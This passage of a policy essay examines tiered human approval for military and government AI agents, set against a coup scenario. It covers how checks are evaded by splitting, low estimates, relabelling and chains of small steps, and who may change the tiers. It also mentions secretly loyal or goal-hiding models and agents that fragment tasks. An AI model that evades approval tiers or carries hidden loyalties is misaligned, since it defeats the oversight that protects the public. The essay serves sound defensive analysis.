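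Much of this is sensible. Drones can kill soldiers while a request awaits approval, and a second identical review finds little. Under the memo, a request that gets no answer for 30 days also goes to the defense secretary's office rather than being approved automatically. But the summary mentions a signed explanation only for refusals. If approvals don't need one, a tired official has a reason to approve. Requiring a one-sentence explanation for both would remove that incentive and add little work.

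The department reissued the guidance in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*), so the details may have changed.

### Estimating the effects of an AI agent's actions

Collateral damage estimation is a good model for sorting an agent's actions. It starts with a quick worst-case assumption and adds closer analysis only if that assumption shows possible harm. For the logistics agent, the software could first assume that a command affects every device its credentials can reach. If the effect would still be trivial, the analysis ends. Otherwise, the software checks the exact targets, and a person estimates the effects only if those targets include something important. As with the delayed fuze, any restriction that lowered the estimate has to be enforced when the agent acts.

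Such estimates are no more reliable than the intelligence behind them. Engineers can measure a warhead's blast radius in tests, but nobody can test a communications cut in the same way, so the estimate of its effects will be rougher. The request should therefore show the source of each important fact and when someone last confirmed it. It should also keep the identification of the target separate from the estimate of harm, because confidence in the harm estimate can distract an approver from doubts about the target's identity.

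An AI system that proposes a target, identifies it and estimates the harm could get all three wrong at once. This may soon be a practical problem. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the US military revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The new doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. But if software prepares everything that human sees, the approval adds little beyond a check for obvious errors.

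### When the reviewed system changes

Under Directive 3000.09, a modified weapon needs a new senior review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures have changed so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes still need testing to show that they haven't weakened critical safety features.

The rule rightly covers changes outside the weapon, because a drone that passed its tests in a desert can be dangerous in a city even if its code hasn't changed. But someone has to decide whether a change is substantial, and the office that wants the update has a reason to call it minor.

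AI agents make this harder because their owners can change the model, its instructions or its tools in an afternoon. Sending every change to three senior officials would soon overwhelm them, so the changes need tiers of their own. For the logistics agent, these might be:

| Change | Check before use |
|---|---|
| New format for a supplier's address | Automatic tests |
| New version of the model, same permissions | Full tests, then approval by an independent test office |
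| New power to revoke radio keys | The same review as a new agent |
| Same software, moved to units near the capital | The same review as a new agent |

The second row matters because the new model may fail in different ways from the old one. Even if the old model placed 3,000 correct parts orders, that record is weak evidence of how the new one will perform. A standing grant that the agent earned through its record should shrink again until the new version has built its own record.

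Software can enforce part of this. The server that executes the agent's actions could store a digest of the approved model, instructions and tools, and refuse requests from any other combination. A digest can also tie an approval to one exact intent. Enforcement is harder when an army rents a model, because the vendor may update it. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a rule that bars outside entities from disabling, degrading or modifying, without prior approval, an AI system that US forces depend on. The rule would prevent unannounced updates, but it could also delay an urgent repair.

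A digest can't detect that the surroundings have changed, so people have to watch the system in use. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Officials from three of the projects didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Even so, a rule requiring a new review after a substantial change won't do much if nobody is watching the system. An expiry date on the approval would at least force someone to review the system again.

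## How actions are moved into a lower tier

The office that wants a software update can avoid a new review by calling the change minor. People who want to avoid live approval have similar options, and four of them recur in human institutions:

| Route | How it might look in the brigade |
|---|---|
| Splitting | Someone pays a $16,000 bill as two payments of $8,000, because payments above $10,000 need approval |
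| Shading the estimate | The general expects to silence a battalion all night, but his request says ten minutes |
| Relabelling | The same request goes in as network maintenance |
| A series of routine steps | The agent delays the battalion's batteries, sends its relay mast for service and moves its spare radios to another depot |

All four leave the written tiers as they are, so someone who can openly change the tiers doesn't need them.

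### Contracts that crowd below a threshold

Public purchasing provides the best evidence, because governments publish both their thresholds and their contracts. If officials avoid a strict procedure, contracts should cluster just below the amount that triggers it.

In July 2006, a Czech reform gave officials a reason to move contracts into a lower tier. Public bodies had generally needed to hold auctions open to any firm. After the reform, officials could pick at least five firms and invite only those to bid if the contract's estimated value was below a threshold, which was 20 million koruna (about $1 million) for construction. The public body's own engineers made the estimate using cost standards that nobody enforced, and firms could bid more than the estimate.

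Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied what happened next. A chapter in Palguta (2016) describes the research in detail. It covers more than 45,000 purchases between 2005 and 2010, worth about $52 billion. To estimate the excess below the threshold, the researchers did the following:

1. They sorted contracts by estimated value into bins 250,000 koruna wide and counted the contracts in each bin.
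2. They fitted a smooth curve to the counts, leaving out the three bins just below the threshold.
3. They extended the curve across those three bins to predict how many contracts would be there if officials ignored the threshold.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the actual count.

The curve predicted about 186 construction contracts just below the threshold. The actual number was 581 higher, so it was roughly four times the prediction.

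This method assumes that the counts would otherwise be smooth, which is doubtful because people like round numbers, and 20 million is a round number. The researchers therefore also compared each bin with the same bin before the reform, when the threshold didn't exist. The excess was smaller but still large:

| | Construction | Services | Goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess contracts, from the curve | 581 | 501 | 282 |
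| Excess as a multiple of the predicted count per bin | 9.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Rise in the bin just below the threshold, compared with before the reform | 156% | 182% | 113% |

The excess estimated from the curve is 1,364 contracts, or 11% of those that used the new procedure. The spike in construction contracts also stayed at 20 million koruna as building costs rose, so officials were probably aiming at the threshold rather than buying things that happened to cost that much.

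Some outcomes of the reform look bad. Czech law let companies issue shares that belonged to whoever held the paper, so nobody could trace the owners. After the reform, the chance that a construction contract just below the threshold went to such a company roughly tripled, rising by about three percentage points. These contracts also cost about nine percentage points more, relative to the official estimate, than similar contracts that went to firms with known owners.

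Palguta cautions that a higher price could mean that an official overpaid a friend, or that the job was bigger than the estimate suggested. The data don't include the quality of the work, so the researchers couldn't calculate the total loss to the public.

### Splitting or honest economising?

A spike in the number of contracts just below a threshold can have several causes. An official might have divided a large contract, recorded a low estimate, or decided to buy less.

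*Rules Versus Discretion in Public Procurement* (Carril, 2019) examined US federal contracts from 2006 to 2016. When the government raised its simplified acquisition threshold from $100,000 to $150,000 at the start of fiscal year 2011, the spike in contracts at the threshold moved to the new amount over about a year.

Carril argues that splitting explains little of the spike. An office that split a $120,000 purchase into contracts of $100,000 and $20,000 would have bought twice from the same supplier or bought the same product twice. Yet the spike was almost unchanged among offices that dealt with a supplier only once in a year, and among those that bought a product only once. The number of contracts also rose when the threshold was raised, though it should have fallen because offices had less reason to split purchases. An office could still hide a split by using two suppliers and two product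 codes, but it seems unlikely that enough offices did so to produce the whole spike.

Carril estimated what officials did instead by using the growth or decline of contracts far from either threshold to predict how many contracts of around $100,000 to $150,000 there would have been without the change. The higher threshold led to about 4,100 more contracts a year and over $500 million in additional spending. This suggests that officials had shrunk some purchases to fit under the lower threshold and given up others.

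Some orders crowd just below an approval threshold because officials are honestly trying to save effort. An official who trims a $104,000 order to $99,000 avoids a lot of paperwork, and the government still gets most of what it wanted.

The stricter rules didn't produce better contracts either. When contracts between $100,000 and $150,000 moved to the simpler procedure, cost overruns fell by about $2,800 per contract, or 32%, and delays fell by about six days, or 7%. These figures measure how smoothly a contract ran rather than the quality of what the government received, but the two were correlated in a sample of computing projects that officials had rated.

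Using a model of these results, Carril estimates that honest and capable officials handle more than 82% of purchases, and that complying with the stricter rules costs about $12,800 per contract. The best threshold in the model is $345,000, close to the $350,000 in force since October 2025. However, Carril estimated the model on contracts from before 2011, when a dollar bought more.

Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025), in *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, tried to separate splitting from low estimates in about 120,000 contracts of Colombia's national government. In one of their examples, a buyer with a limit of $7,112 needs something that should cost $7,250. The buyer can write down an estimate of $6,900 (shifting) or make two purchases of $4,000 (splitting).

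Colombian public bodies face different thresholds depending on their budgets, so the researchers could compare bodies of nearly the same size, only one of which had a threshold at a given amount. They also searched for sets of contracts from one buyer with similar types, dates, values and durations, which might be pieces of a single purchase. Shifting was the main form of manipulation at the lower threshold, while splitting seemed to be at the higher one. Manipulation at the lower threshold did little harm. It didn't reduce the number of bids, for example, or lead the same firms to win more often.

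The three countries' results may differ because their institutions differ. Ivars and Olave Cruz cite research suggesting that officials' discretion does more damage where institutions are weak. Every Colombian purchase in their data also went through some kind of auction, so an official who got a purchase below a threshold still couldn't choose the winner.

An organisation can look for the same pattern in its agents' actions. If the logistics agent may spend up to $2,000 per order, an auditor can compare the number of orders between $1,900 and $2,000 with the number a smooth curve predicts. A spike is a reason to read those orders, but it doesn't prove misconduct. It may also mean the threshold is too low.

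However, Carril's conclusion does not apply to a tier that guards against a coup. Relaxing the rules makes sense in the model because most officials are honest and a bad purchase wastes only a limited amount of money.

### Rolling totals and their gaps

US banking law deals with splitting in two ways. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury, and they must add together a customer's transactions within one business day. Someone who deposits $9,500 on each of twelve days stays below the daily limit, but commits a separate crime, called structuring, if the purpose is to avoid the report. This applies even if the person earned the money honestly, and the usual maximum penalty is five years in prison.

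The offence covers schemes that the daily total misses, but a prosecutor has to prove their purpose. A shopkeeper who takes in $9,500 a day and deposits it each evening looks the same in the bank's records as someone hiding a large sum. The federal purchasing rule has the same difficulty. As Carril quotes it, the rule bars officials from breaking up a purchase "merely to permit use of simplified acquisition procedures", but an official can usually offer some other reason for making two purchases.

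A rolling total can catch split payments without proof that anyone meant to avoid approval. Suppose payments above $10,000 need live approval, and someone makes twelve payments of $9,500 to one recipient. Without a total, $114,000 goes out unapproved. If the system also requires approval once a recipient's monthly total passes $25,000, the first two payments go ahead because they add up to $19,000. The third needs approval because it would bring the total to $28,500.

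The person can still change the timing or the recipients:

| How the twelve payments go out | Amount that goes through unapproved |
|---|---|
| One recipient, all in one month | $19,000 |
| One recipient, two a month for six months | $114,000 |
| Six companies, two payments each, all in one month | $114,000 |

A second total over a longer period helps catch payments that are spread out over time. With a limit of $60,000 a year per recipient, someone making two payments a month would need approval for the seventh payment. Splitting the money among six companies is harder to stop, because the system has to know that the same person owns them. This kind of total would not have worked against the anonymous Czech companies. The organisation could add a total for each person who requests payments, or refuse standing grants for recipients whose owners it can't identify.

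Limits on totals also flag legitimate payments. If a supplier sends an $8,000 invoice every week, the fourth payment each month would need approval. The organisation can give established suppliers a higher limit, but someone has to maintain those limits. When a total does trigger approval, the approver should see the whole series of payments, because a third payment of $9,500 looks ordinary on its own.

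### Checking the estimate

Totals don't help if the numbers in them are wrong. The Czech spike was smallest for goods, perhaps because anyone can look up the price of a computer, while it is harder to show that an estimate for a road or a consultant is too low. Low estimates are also hard to disprove for most of the consequences that matter for an army's agent. A general can say that a communications cut will last ten minutes, and an analyst under pressure can estimate five civilian deaths instead of six.

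The obvious defence is to have an independent rater, who doesn't work for the person who wants the action, make the estimate. This costs money and takes time, so an organisation might use independent raters mainly for estimates slightly below a threshold. The rater should also check a random sample of much lower estimates, because if people know that only estimates within 20% of the threshold are checked, they will write estimates 21% below it. Much lower estimates are harder to fake, since they have to be further from the truth.

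Making the estimate binding also helps. A Czech official could estimate a contract at 19 million koruna and then accept a bid of 22 million, so there was no penalty for a low estimate. In Colombia, 13% of contracts that used the simplest auction cost more than the estimate. An organisation could instead require approval as soon as the actual cost passes the threshold. Likewise, a communications cut that expires automatically would hold the general to the ten minutes he requested.

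Binding estimates have a drawback too. Projects can run over budget even when the estimates were honest, and stopping a project halfway can be worse than finishing it. The communications cut is easier to handle because restoring the link is usually safe. With a half-built bridge, it is probably better to let work continue briefly while the approvers decide.

### Relabelling a planned strike as self-defence

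According to Stars and Stripes (2021), US strikes to defend ground troops in combat, or to stop a fast-developing threat, went through less strict approval procedures than planned strikes. This gave people a reason to mislabel planned strikes as defensive or urgent.

In December 2021, The New York Times reported allegations about Talon Anvil, a secret American strike cell that ran a large part of the air war against Islamic State in Syria. People who had worked with the cell said it often sidestepped procedures meant to protect civilians. Officials told the newspaper that the cell had improperly claimed self-defence on many missions, even when the targets were far from the fighting. Dave Philipps, one of the reporters, said in Fresh Air's *Journalist says U.S. air war against ISIS killed countless civilians in Syria* that the cell increasingly sidestepped the rules as the war went on.

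Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who helped write a 2018 report on civilian casualties, told the Times that the rate of civilian casualties in Syria had risen significantly in each year the cell operated. He said it was ten times the rate in similar operations in Afghanistan. His account is consistent with the allegation but doesn't prove it, because a correctly labelled strike can also kill civilians.

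The Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells*, an article published at West Point, disputes the Times's account, objecting that it painted "an inhuman picture" of the operators. The article also stresses that American forces fight differently from Russian forces, which have deliberately targeted Syrian hospitals and schools. That comparison doesn't show whether the cell used the self-defence label honestly.

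If the allegation is true, the cell's structure helps explain it. According to The Week's summary of the Times report, the authority to order strikes belonged to the highest-ranking enlisted operator on duty, often a sergeant. The person who wanted a strike could then also decide which procedure applied to it.

The defence is to rate an action by its effect and circumstances, whatever label the request gives it. For a strike, software could check how far the target is from friendly troops and whether those troops have reported an attack. But this information can be missing or late, and wrongly refusing a strike in real self-defence can kill soldiers. A reasonable compromise is to let a self-defence label speed up the strike while automatically sending the record to reviewers outside the unit, who also compare how often each unit uses the label. The review would come too late for the first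 victims of a false label, but it could keep the misuse from continuing for years.

"Emergency" is another label of this kind. US law requires the government to notify Congress of large arms transfers and give it time to review them. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo certified an emergency, which waived this review for 22 transfers, worth about $8.1 billion, to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. Members of Congress had been holding up 15 of them, mainly because of civilian deaths from Saudi-led air strikes in Yemen. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that the certification met the law's requirements. But the law doesn't define an emergency, and the inspectors didn't judge whether one existed.

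Pompeo cited attacks backed by Iran, and three earlier presidents had used the same power. The delivery dates are harder to reconcile with urgency, because the department expected some deliveries to begin only in 2020 or later. An army could let an emergency approval expire if nobody acts on it within, for example, thirty days. That limit would be too strict for weapons that take a year to build, but it would suit an agent that can act in seconds.

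### A large result from routine approvals

The inspectors also looked at transfers too small to require notifying Congress. For Saudi Arabia and the Emirates, the government had to notify Congress of transfers of major defense equipment worth more than $14 million and of other defense articles or services worth more than $50 million. Between January 2017 and the review in late 2019, the department approved 4,221 transfers below these thresholds, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total, which is more than the whole emergency package.

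Some of these transfers included parts for precision-guided munitions, the same kind of weapon that members of Congress were holding up in larger sales. An under secretary told the Secretary of State in 2018 and 2019 that the department intended to keep approving the smaller transfers despite those holds.

All of this was lawful, and the inspectors didn't claim that anyone had divided a large sale. The average transfer was worth about $2.7 million, so most were probably well below any threshold. Townhall, a conservative news site, quotes an unnamed senior official as saying that every administration since 1976 had followed the same practice. This is a good answer to a charge of evasion, but Congress still received no notice of $11.2 billion in transfers because no single one was large enough to require it.

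A rolling total for each country would have changed that. If every additional $500 million had required a notice, Congress would have received about eight a year for the two countries together, which is a small burden. But notices wouldn't have stopped the munition parts unless an objection to a large transfer also applied to smaller transfers of the same item.

The logistics agent could use a similar rule. If the approvers reject a request to cut a battalion's communications, then for the next month any action that weakens that battalion's links, however small, should need the same approval. The rule would delay some real repairs, but only for that battalion and that month.

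A harmful combination of routine steps is hardest to catch when the steps are of different kinds. Delayed batteries, a relay mast in the workshop and radios in the wrong depot have no common unit, so the system can't add them up to see that the battalion is about to lose contact. It has to check their combined result instead. Before each action, it could check whether the battalion would still have two working links to someone outside its chain of command, and send the action for approval if it wouldn't. Someone has to decide in advance which conditions matter enough to check, and the system needs accurate records of batteries, masts and radios.

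AI agents can cause this problem without anyone trying to evade a check, because they normally split a task into many small steps and may give some of them to other agents. Totals and checks on results therefore have to cover the whole task, across every agent involved. A ban on deliberate splitting does little here, because there may be no intent to prove.

### When audits deter

Some actions will still end up in the wrong tier, so an organisation should audit a random sample of the lowest tier. If the sample weren't random, people would learn which actions nobody reads. Auditing 2% of the logistics agent's 10,000 daily actions, at three minutes each, takes ten hours a day, compared with 500 hours to approve them all. Audits also don't delay any actions, but they find harm only after it has happened.

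Audits can discourage people from cheating in the first place. For someone who cares only about the expected gain, this works when

q·F > G

where q is the chance of detection, F is the penalty and G is the gain from cheating.

Suppose an official would make $20,000 from the twelve payments of $9,500. Auditors check 2% of payments and recognise a false one half the time, so each payment has a 1% chance of detection. Over twelve payments, the chance of at least one detection is 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. To deter the official, the penalty must therefore cost them more than about $176,000, which might mean losing a career. If auditors check 10% of payments, the chance rises to 46%, and a penalty of about $44,000 is enough.

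Splitting a payment increases the risk of detection here because each piece gives auditors another chance to notice something wrong, but only if they follow up one suspicious payment by looking for the rest. Penalties for splitting itself also help, since the official then risks punishment even if every payment bought something real. But if the penalties are harsh and the rules are vague, honest staff will send ordinary purchases for approval to protect themselves, and the queue will grow again.

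The penalty has to fall on a person, because an agent has no career or savings to lose. The organisation should hold responsible whoever gave the instruction or set up the agent. When the agent puts actions in the wrong tier without being told to, an audit can still find the error, but the threat of punishment won't prevent it.

Deterrence fails against someone who expects to control the auditors. If a general plans a coup and believes that he will succeed with probability s, he expects to face a penalty only if the coup fails. The condition becomes

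q·(1 − s)·F > G

If he puts his chance of success at 80%, even a 46% chance of detection leaves him with a 9% chance of punishment, and he stands to gain control of a country. Raising the penalty doesn't help much, because a failed coup already carries the heaviest sentence available, and another five years for splitting payments won't deter him. The audit may also come too late. If auditors read Monday's actions on Friday and he takes power on Wednesday, they will be working for him by the time they find the evidence.

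Auditors can lose their jobs in far less extreme circumstances. The administration fired the State Department's inspector general, Steve Linick, in May 2020, before his office had finished the arms report. According to Axios' *IG report* (2020), Pompeo denied that he had arranged the firing because of Linick's investigations. Linick's temporary replacement withdrew from the matter, and the deputy, Diana Shaw, completed the report and sent it to Congress. The department still withheld parts of a classified annex from Congress, including information that Linick's former office considered necessary to understand its one recommendation.

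## Who may set and change the tiers

A general who can change the tiers can avoid strict approval without splitting an action or relabeling it. He can move "cut a unit's communications" to a tier that needs one signature, appoint approvers who agree with him, or order engineers to retrain the sorter until it classifies the cut as maintenance. Each step may be within his authority, and every later cut will then comply with the rules.

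Adding approvers to the action itself doesn't help. Suppose a cut needs three approvers, but one administrator can move it to a tier that needs only one. The general then has to win over two people, the administrator and one officer. If the army raises the number of approvers from three to ten, he still needs only those two. More generally, if an action needs k consents now, changing its tier takes m, and the action needs j afterwards, the number of people he needs is

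min(k, m + j)

The number is lower still if one person can both change the tier and approve the action.

In its report on AI-enabled coups, Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but it still expects safeguards to reduce the risk. Some safeguards, such as terms of service enforced by software, can't be removed by one person alone. A leader may also never think of seizing power if no clear opportunity appears.

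### A procedure for changing a tier

Loosening a tier disables a check, so it should need at least as much approval as the most consequential action it would release. Tightening a tier usually risks only delay, so it can be much easier. A procedure might look like this, with invented periods:

| | Stricter treatment | Looser treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order it | Any one top-tier approver | All top-tier approvers together |
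| When it takes effect | At once | After 60 days |
| Notice to an outside body | The same day | Before the 60 days begin |
| How long it lasts | 30 days, unless all the approvers confirm it | 180 days, after which the old tier returns |

The delay has to be long enough for the outside body to read the notice, understand it and stop the change. If the body is a legislature, the 60 days shouldn't include its summer recess. If notice comes only after a change takes effect, as with waivers of the US weapons review, the army may already have used its new freedom before the outside body can object.

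The power to tighten tiers also needs limits. An officer could cripple the air defences by requiring three signatures for each interception, so the rules should exempt actions from tightening where a short delay can kill. Whoever tightens a tier should also have to use the existing approvers. Otherwise the general could make himself the approver of a loyal battalion's fuel supply and present the change as a tightening.

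Many changes can loosen approval requirements without looking like changes to a tier, including a new version of the sorter, a new definition of "unit" or a new list of approvers. One test is to run past and invented requests through the old and new versions. If any request needs fewer approvers than before, or approvers from fewer institutions, the change counts as a loosening. The test can miss cases that nobody thought to include, so an independent office should choose the test requests and keep some secret from the engineers.

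The EU has a partial model for changing tiers. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act, the European Commission can change some of the Act's classification rules itself. A change takes effect only if neither the Parliament nor the Council objects within three months, which either can extend by another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, normally from the day after the decision to revoke it is published.

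An army would need to change this model in two ways. First, revoking the Commission's power leaves its earlier changes in force, but an outside body that lost trust in a general would also want to restore the old tiers. Second, the Commission's power lasts five years and renews automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes it. Renewing a loosened tier should instead require fresh approval.

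### Moving the communications cut to a lower tier

Suppose cutting a unit's communications requires three approvers, including one outside the general's command, and the general asks to let a single officer approve it. He has a good reason for asking, because the enemy captured nine radios in the past six months and listened on each for about 40 minutes while the approvers responded.

His staff first have to write down the exact change and submit it separately, because the approvers might not notice it among forty technical updates. The office that runs the sorter then tests the proposal and finds that it would let one officer cut off any unit in the army, including the battalion near the capital.

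The approvers review the nine cases and find that in eight of them, it would have been enough to revoke the captured radio's key, which one officer can already approve. Only the ninth required cutting off a whole company. The approvers therefore propose a narrower change: one officer may cut off a unit of up to 150 people, outside the country, for ten minutes, at most once a day per unit. Without the daily limit, an officer could keep a company cut off all night by repeating the ten-minute cutoff.

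The legislature's defence committee receives the new wording, the test results and any approver's objections. If the committee doesn't stop the change within 60 days, the radio server starts to apply the new rule. The old rule returns after 180 days unless the approvers consent again and the committee gets another notice.

The wait does little harm to an honest general. At the same rate, the enemy would capture three radios in 60 days, and an average of 0.33 of those captures would need a wider cut, which amounts to about 13 minutes of enemy listening. A general planning a coup next week would get even the broad version too late, and the request would warn the committee.

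A patient general could ask a year ahead, while everyone still trusts him. The expiry date helps because he would have to ask again, perhaps after people had begun to worry about him.

### Who could hold the power

Someone has to decide which actions belong in the top tier and consent to later changes. Each candidate is a useful check on some people and a poor check on others:

| Who sets the tiers | Whom this checks | How someone could capture it |
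|---|---|---|
| The agency that operates the AI | Its junior staff | Its head orders the change |
| A legislature | The executive | The leader's party wins a majority, or officials keep it uninformed |
| A court or inspector | Officials who break a written rule | The leader appoints or fires them, or withholds records |
| The AI developer | Its customers, including governments | Its executives seek power, or a government threatens the company |
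| Several of these together | Each of the others | One movement gains control of all of them |

The operating agency knows the work best and can correct a bad rule in an afternoon, but it can remove a safeguard just as quickly. Forethought points out in its post on government deployment that US limits on autonomous weapons rest on a department directive that officials could rescind at any time, and the president has already ordered its revision.

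A legislature can fix the tiers in a law that the executive can't change alone. In the United States, Congress passes defence and intelligence bills every year, so it has a regular chance to revise the rules. But legislatures often have too little access to secret programmes and too few staff who understand the technology. A legislature could decide which effects always need outside approval, such as isolating a unit from everyone outside its chain of command, but it should leave technical details, such as lists of radio commands, to others.

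Courts and inspectors can judge whether an official followed the rule, but they usually learn of a possible violation only if someone complains. Forethought suggests that software could automatically flag suspicious AI behaviour to a congressional committee or to something like the secret US court that reviews surveillance requests. Software could also flag every change that loosens a tier. A court still can't do much about a foolish change that the law permits, and a leader can fire an inspector, as happened to the State Department's inspector general.

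An AI developer is outside the chain of command, so a general can't reassign it. But it may not know what its model is doing, because government contracts often forbid it to keep any data. A government can also switch to another provider. Forethought recommends that militaries buy AI from several providers, so that no one company's model controls the whole force. But this also lets a leader choose the provider most willing to comply.

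Authority over the tiers is probably best divided. The legislature would define the top tier, the agency would propose changes, and an independent office would run the sorter and the servers. Loosening a tier would need consent from the agency, the inspector and a legislative committee that includes the opposition. This would be slower, and any of the three could block a sensible change for political reasons. It would also fail if one movement controlled all three, though its leader would need far more supporters than if he could change the tiers himself.

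### How the EU lets companies exempt themselves

Two existing schemes let regulated organisations do much of the classifying themselves. Neither covers individual AI actions, but both show how much an organisation can gain by choosing its own tier.

The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications. Under Article 6(3), the company that provides a listed system can decide that it isn't high-risk if the system poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. One ground is that the system does only preparatory work. The Act's recital, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, gives indexing files and translating documents as examples. Under Article 6(4), the company has to document its assessment before it sells the system and register the system in a public database, but it doesn't need anyone's agreement.

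Some cases will be hard to classify. A company might call its software for summarising job applications preparatory because a recruiter makes the decision. But if the summary leaves out a candidate's best qualification, the recruiter may never learn of it. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) address such questions, but state that they aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

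When the EU revised the Act in 2026, the Commission proposed to end registration for these self-exempted systems. The Parliament and the Council restored it with less content, as *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Entries no longer include the short summary of why the system isn't high-risk or the list of member states where it is available, both of which were in the original text (European Union, 2024).

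An outsider can still see which ground a company relies on, but not its reasons. National authorities can ask for the full assessment, but they need some cause, and a weak summary might have given them one. Dropping the summary saves companies little, because they have to write the full assessment anyway.

Nobody can yet tell how often companies will use the exemption, since the high-risk rules for listed uses apply only from 2 December 2027.

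### How US agencies decide what is "high-impact"

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the US president's office, sets rules for AI in federal agencies. In April 2025 its director issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), which classes AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must take precautions with high-impact AI, including testing it, assessing its impact, monitoring it and, where appropriate, giving people an appeal.

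The memorandum presumes that some uses are high-impact, but an agency can decide otherwise. It can also keep the label and waive a particular practice. The two routes have very different requirements:

| | Finding that a use isn't high-impact | Waiving a required practice |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An "appropriate agency official", who notifies the chief AI officer in writing | The chief AI officer, who can't delegate the decision |
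| Report to OMB | On request | Within 30 days |
| Yearly renewal | Not required | Required |
| What the agency escapes | All the required practices | Only the practice it waives |

An agency that wants to avoid the practices therefore has good reason to remove the label rather than seek a waiver. The chief AI officer decides when to exempt AI and can restore the label at any time, but Vought also gives that officer the job of promoting the agency's AI goals.

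Agencies publish yearly inventories of their AI uses. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies. According to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), agencies classified 445 uses as high-impact and decided that another 110 were presumed high-impact but did not qualify. They exempted about one use for every four they classified as high-impact.

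The high-impact share was about 12% in 2025. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* compares this with roughly 16% in 2024, under an earlier label for uses that affected rights or safety. The definition changed, and NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425 when it began to include research, so the fall doesn't prove that agencies evaded the rules. Without NASA, which has one high-impact use, the 2025 share would be about 14%.

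Many of the 110 exemptions relied on the phrase "principal basis". Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that this definition is extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's policy, said it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision at all. FedScoop also found in agencies' compliance plans that they differ in how carefully they check.

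A general could also argue that the agent only advises if an officer signs each order, even when that officer has no other source of information. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes a definition that would close this gap for weapons. It covers risky machine-learning systems that advise on lethal force, whether or not a person oversees them. The definition is based on how a system behaves, regardless of whether its owner calls it autonomous.

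Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to adopt the required practices or stop using the AI. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what they did:

- The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two office assistants at a national laboratory.
- The Environmental Protection Agency removed it from a system that manages records.
- The Department of Veterans Affairs reported on the required practices for 90 deployed uses and withdrew four others from active use.
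- Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no updated inventory when FedScoop reported.

An office assistant may well not be high-impact, so some of these corrections could have been made in good faith. The rule is also meant to make agencies withdraw AI that doesn't comply. Still, the agencies removed labels around the date when keeping them became burdensome, and no outside body had to agree. Energy was also one of the few agencies with a waiver in use, which fits the idea that agencies find it easier to remove a label than to use a waiver.

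The public can at least see some of these choices. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), an agency can't withhold an entry from its AI inventory just to avoid embarrassment or to conceal a violation of law. But the inventory excludes the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, and the memorandum doesn't cover national security systems. The public therefore learns least about the agencies that someone planning a coup would most want to control.

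Self-classification is still reasonable for low-consequence uses, since no outside body could review thousands of them. An outside body could check a random sample and require its approval only for exemptions from the top tier.

### An AI that refuses without valid approval

Tiers are easier to bypass when the AI obeys any order. A developer could instead train the AI to refuse every top-tier action unless separate software confirms that the signatures for that exact action are valid. If the general took control of the radio server and switched off its checks, the logistics agent would still refuse to cut off the battalion.

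This rule requires less judgment from the AI than a rule against unlawful orders. The agent only has to determine whether the action belongs in the top tier and whether the signatures are missing, not whether the general is defending the constitution or attacking it. It should rely on the software that verifies signatures, because a model may accept a message that falsely claims someone has approved.

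The main objection is that the rule moves power to whoever trains the AI. A developer could remove the refusal in a later version, or train the model to accept a secret phrase instead of signatures. Forethought considers leaders of AI projects the greatest source of this danger. A chief executive whose staff are mostly AI could order them to make the next model secretly loyal to the executive. Each model could then pass that loyalty on to its successor without any other person knowing. Researchers have built demonstration models that hide their goals until they can act on them.

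A developer could also train the AI to refuse orders that have all the required signatures. That would give the developer a veto over an elected government, which is a strong reason to keep any such rule narrow and public.

Forethought recommends that developers examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. Tests of the finished model alone might never include the secret phrase. Forethought also recommends security strong enough to stop a developer's own senior executives from tampering. A developer might not expose its own chief executive, so an army should have outsiders repeat the examination. The army should also treat retraining as a possible loosening and require the same approvals and delay.

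Even then, refusal by the AI works best as a second safeguard, alongside a server that checks signatures independently. With both in place, neither a corrupt developer nor a corrupt server office can use the agent without the other. The developer can still block an action by making the AI refuse, so an army would need another company's model, or trained people, to carry out a valid order that the developer blocked.

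### Entrenchment, shared aims and faster rivals

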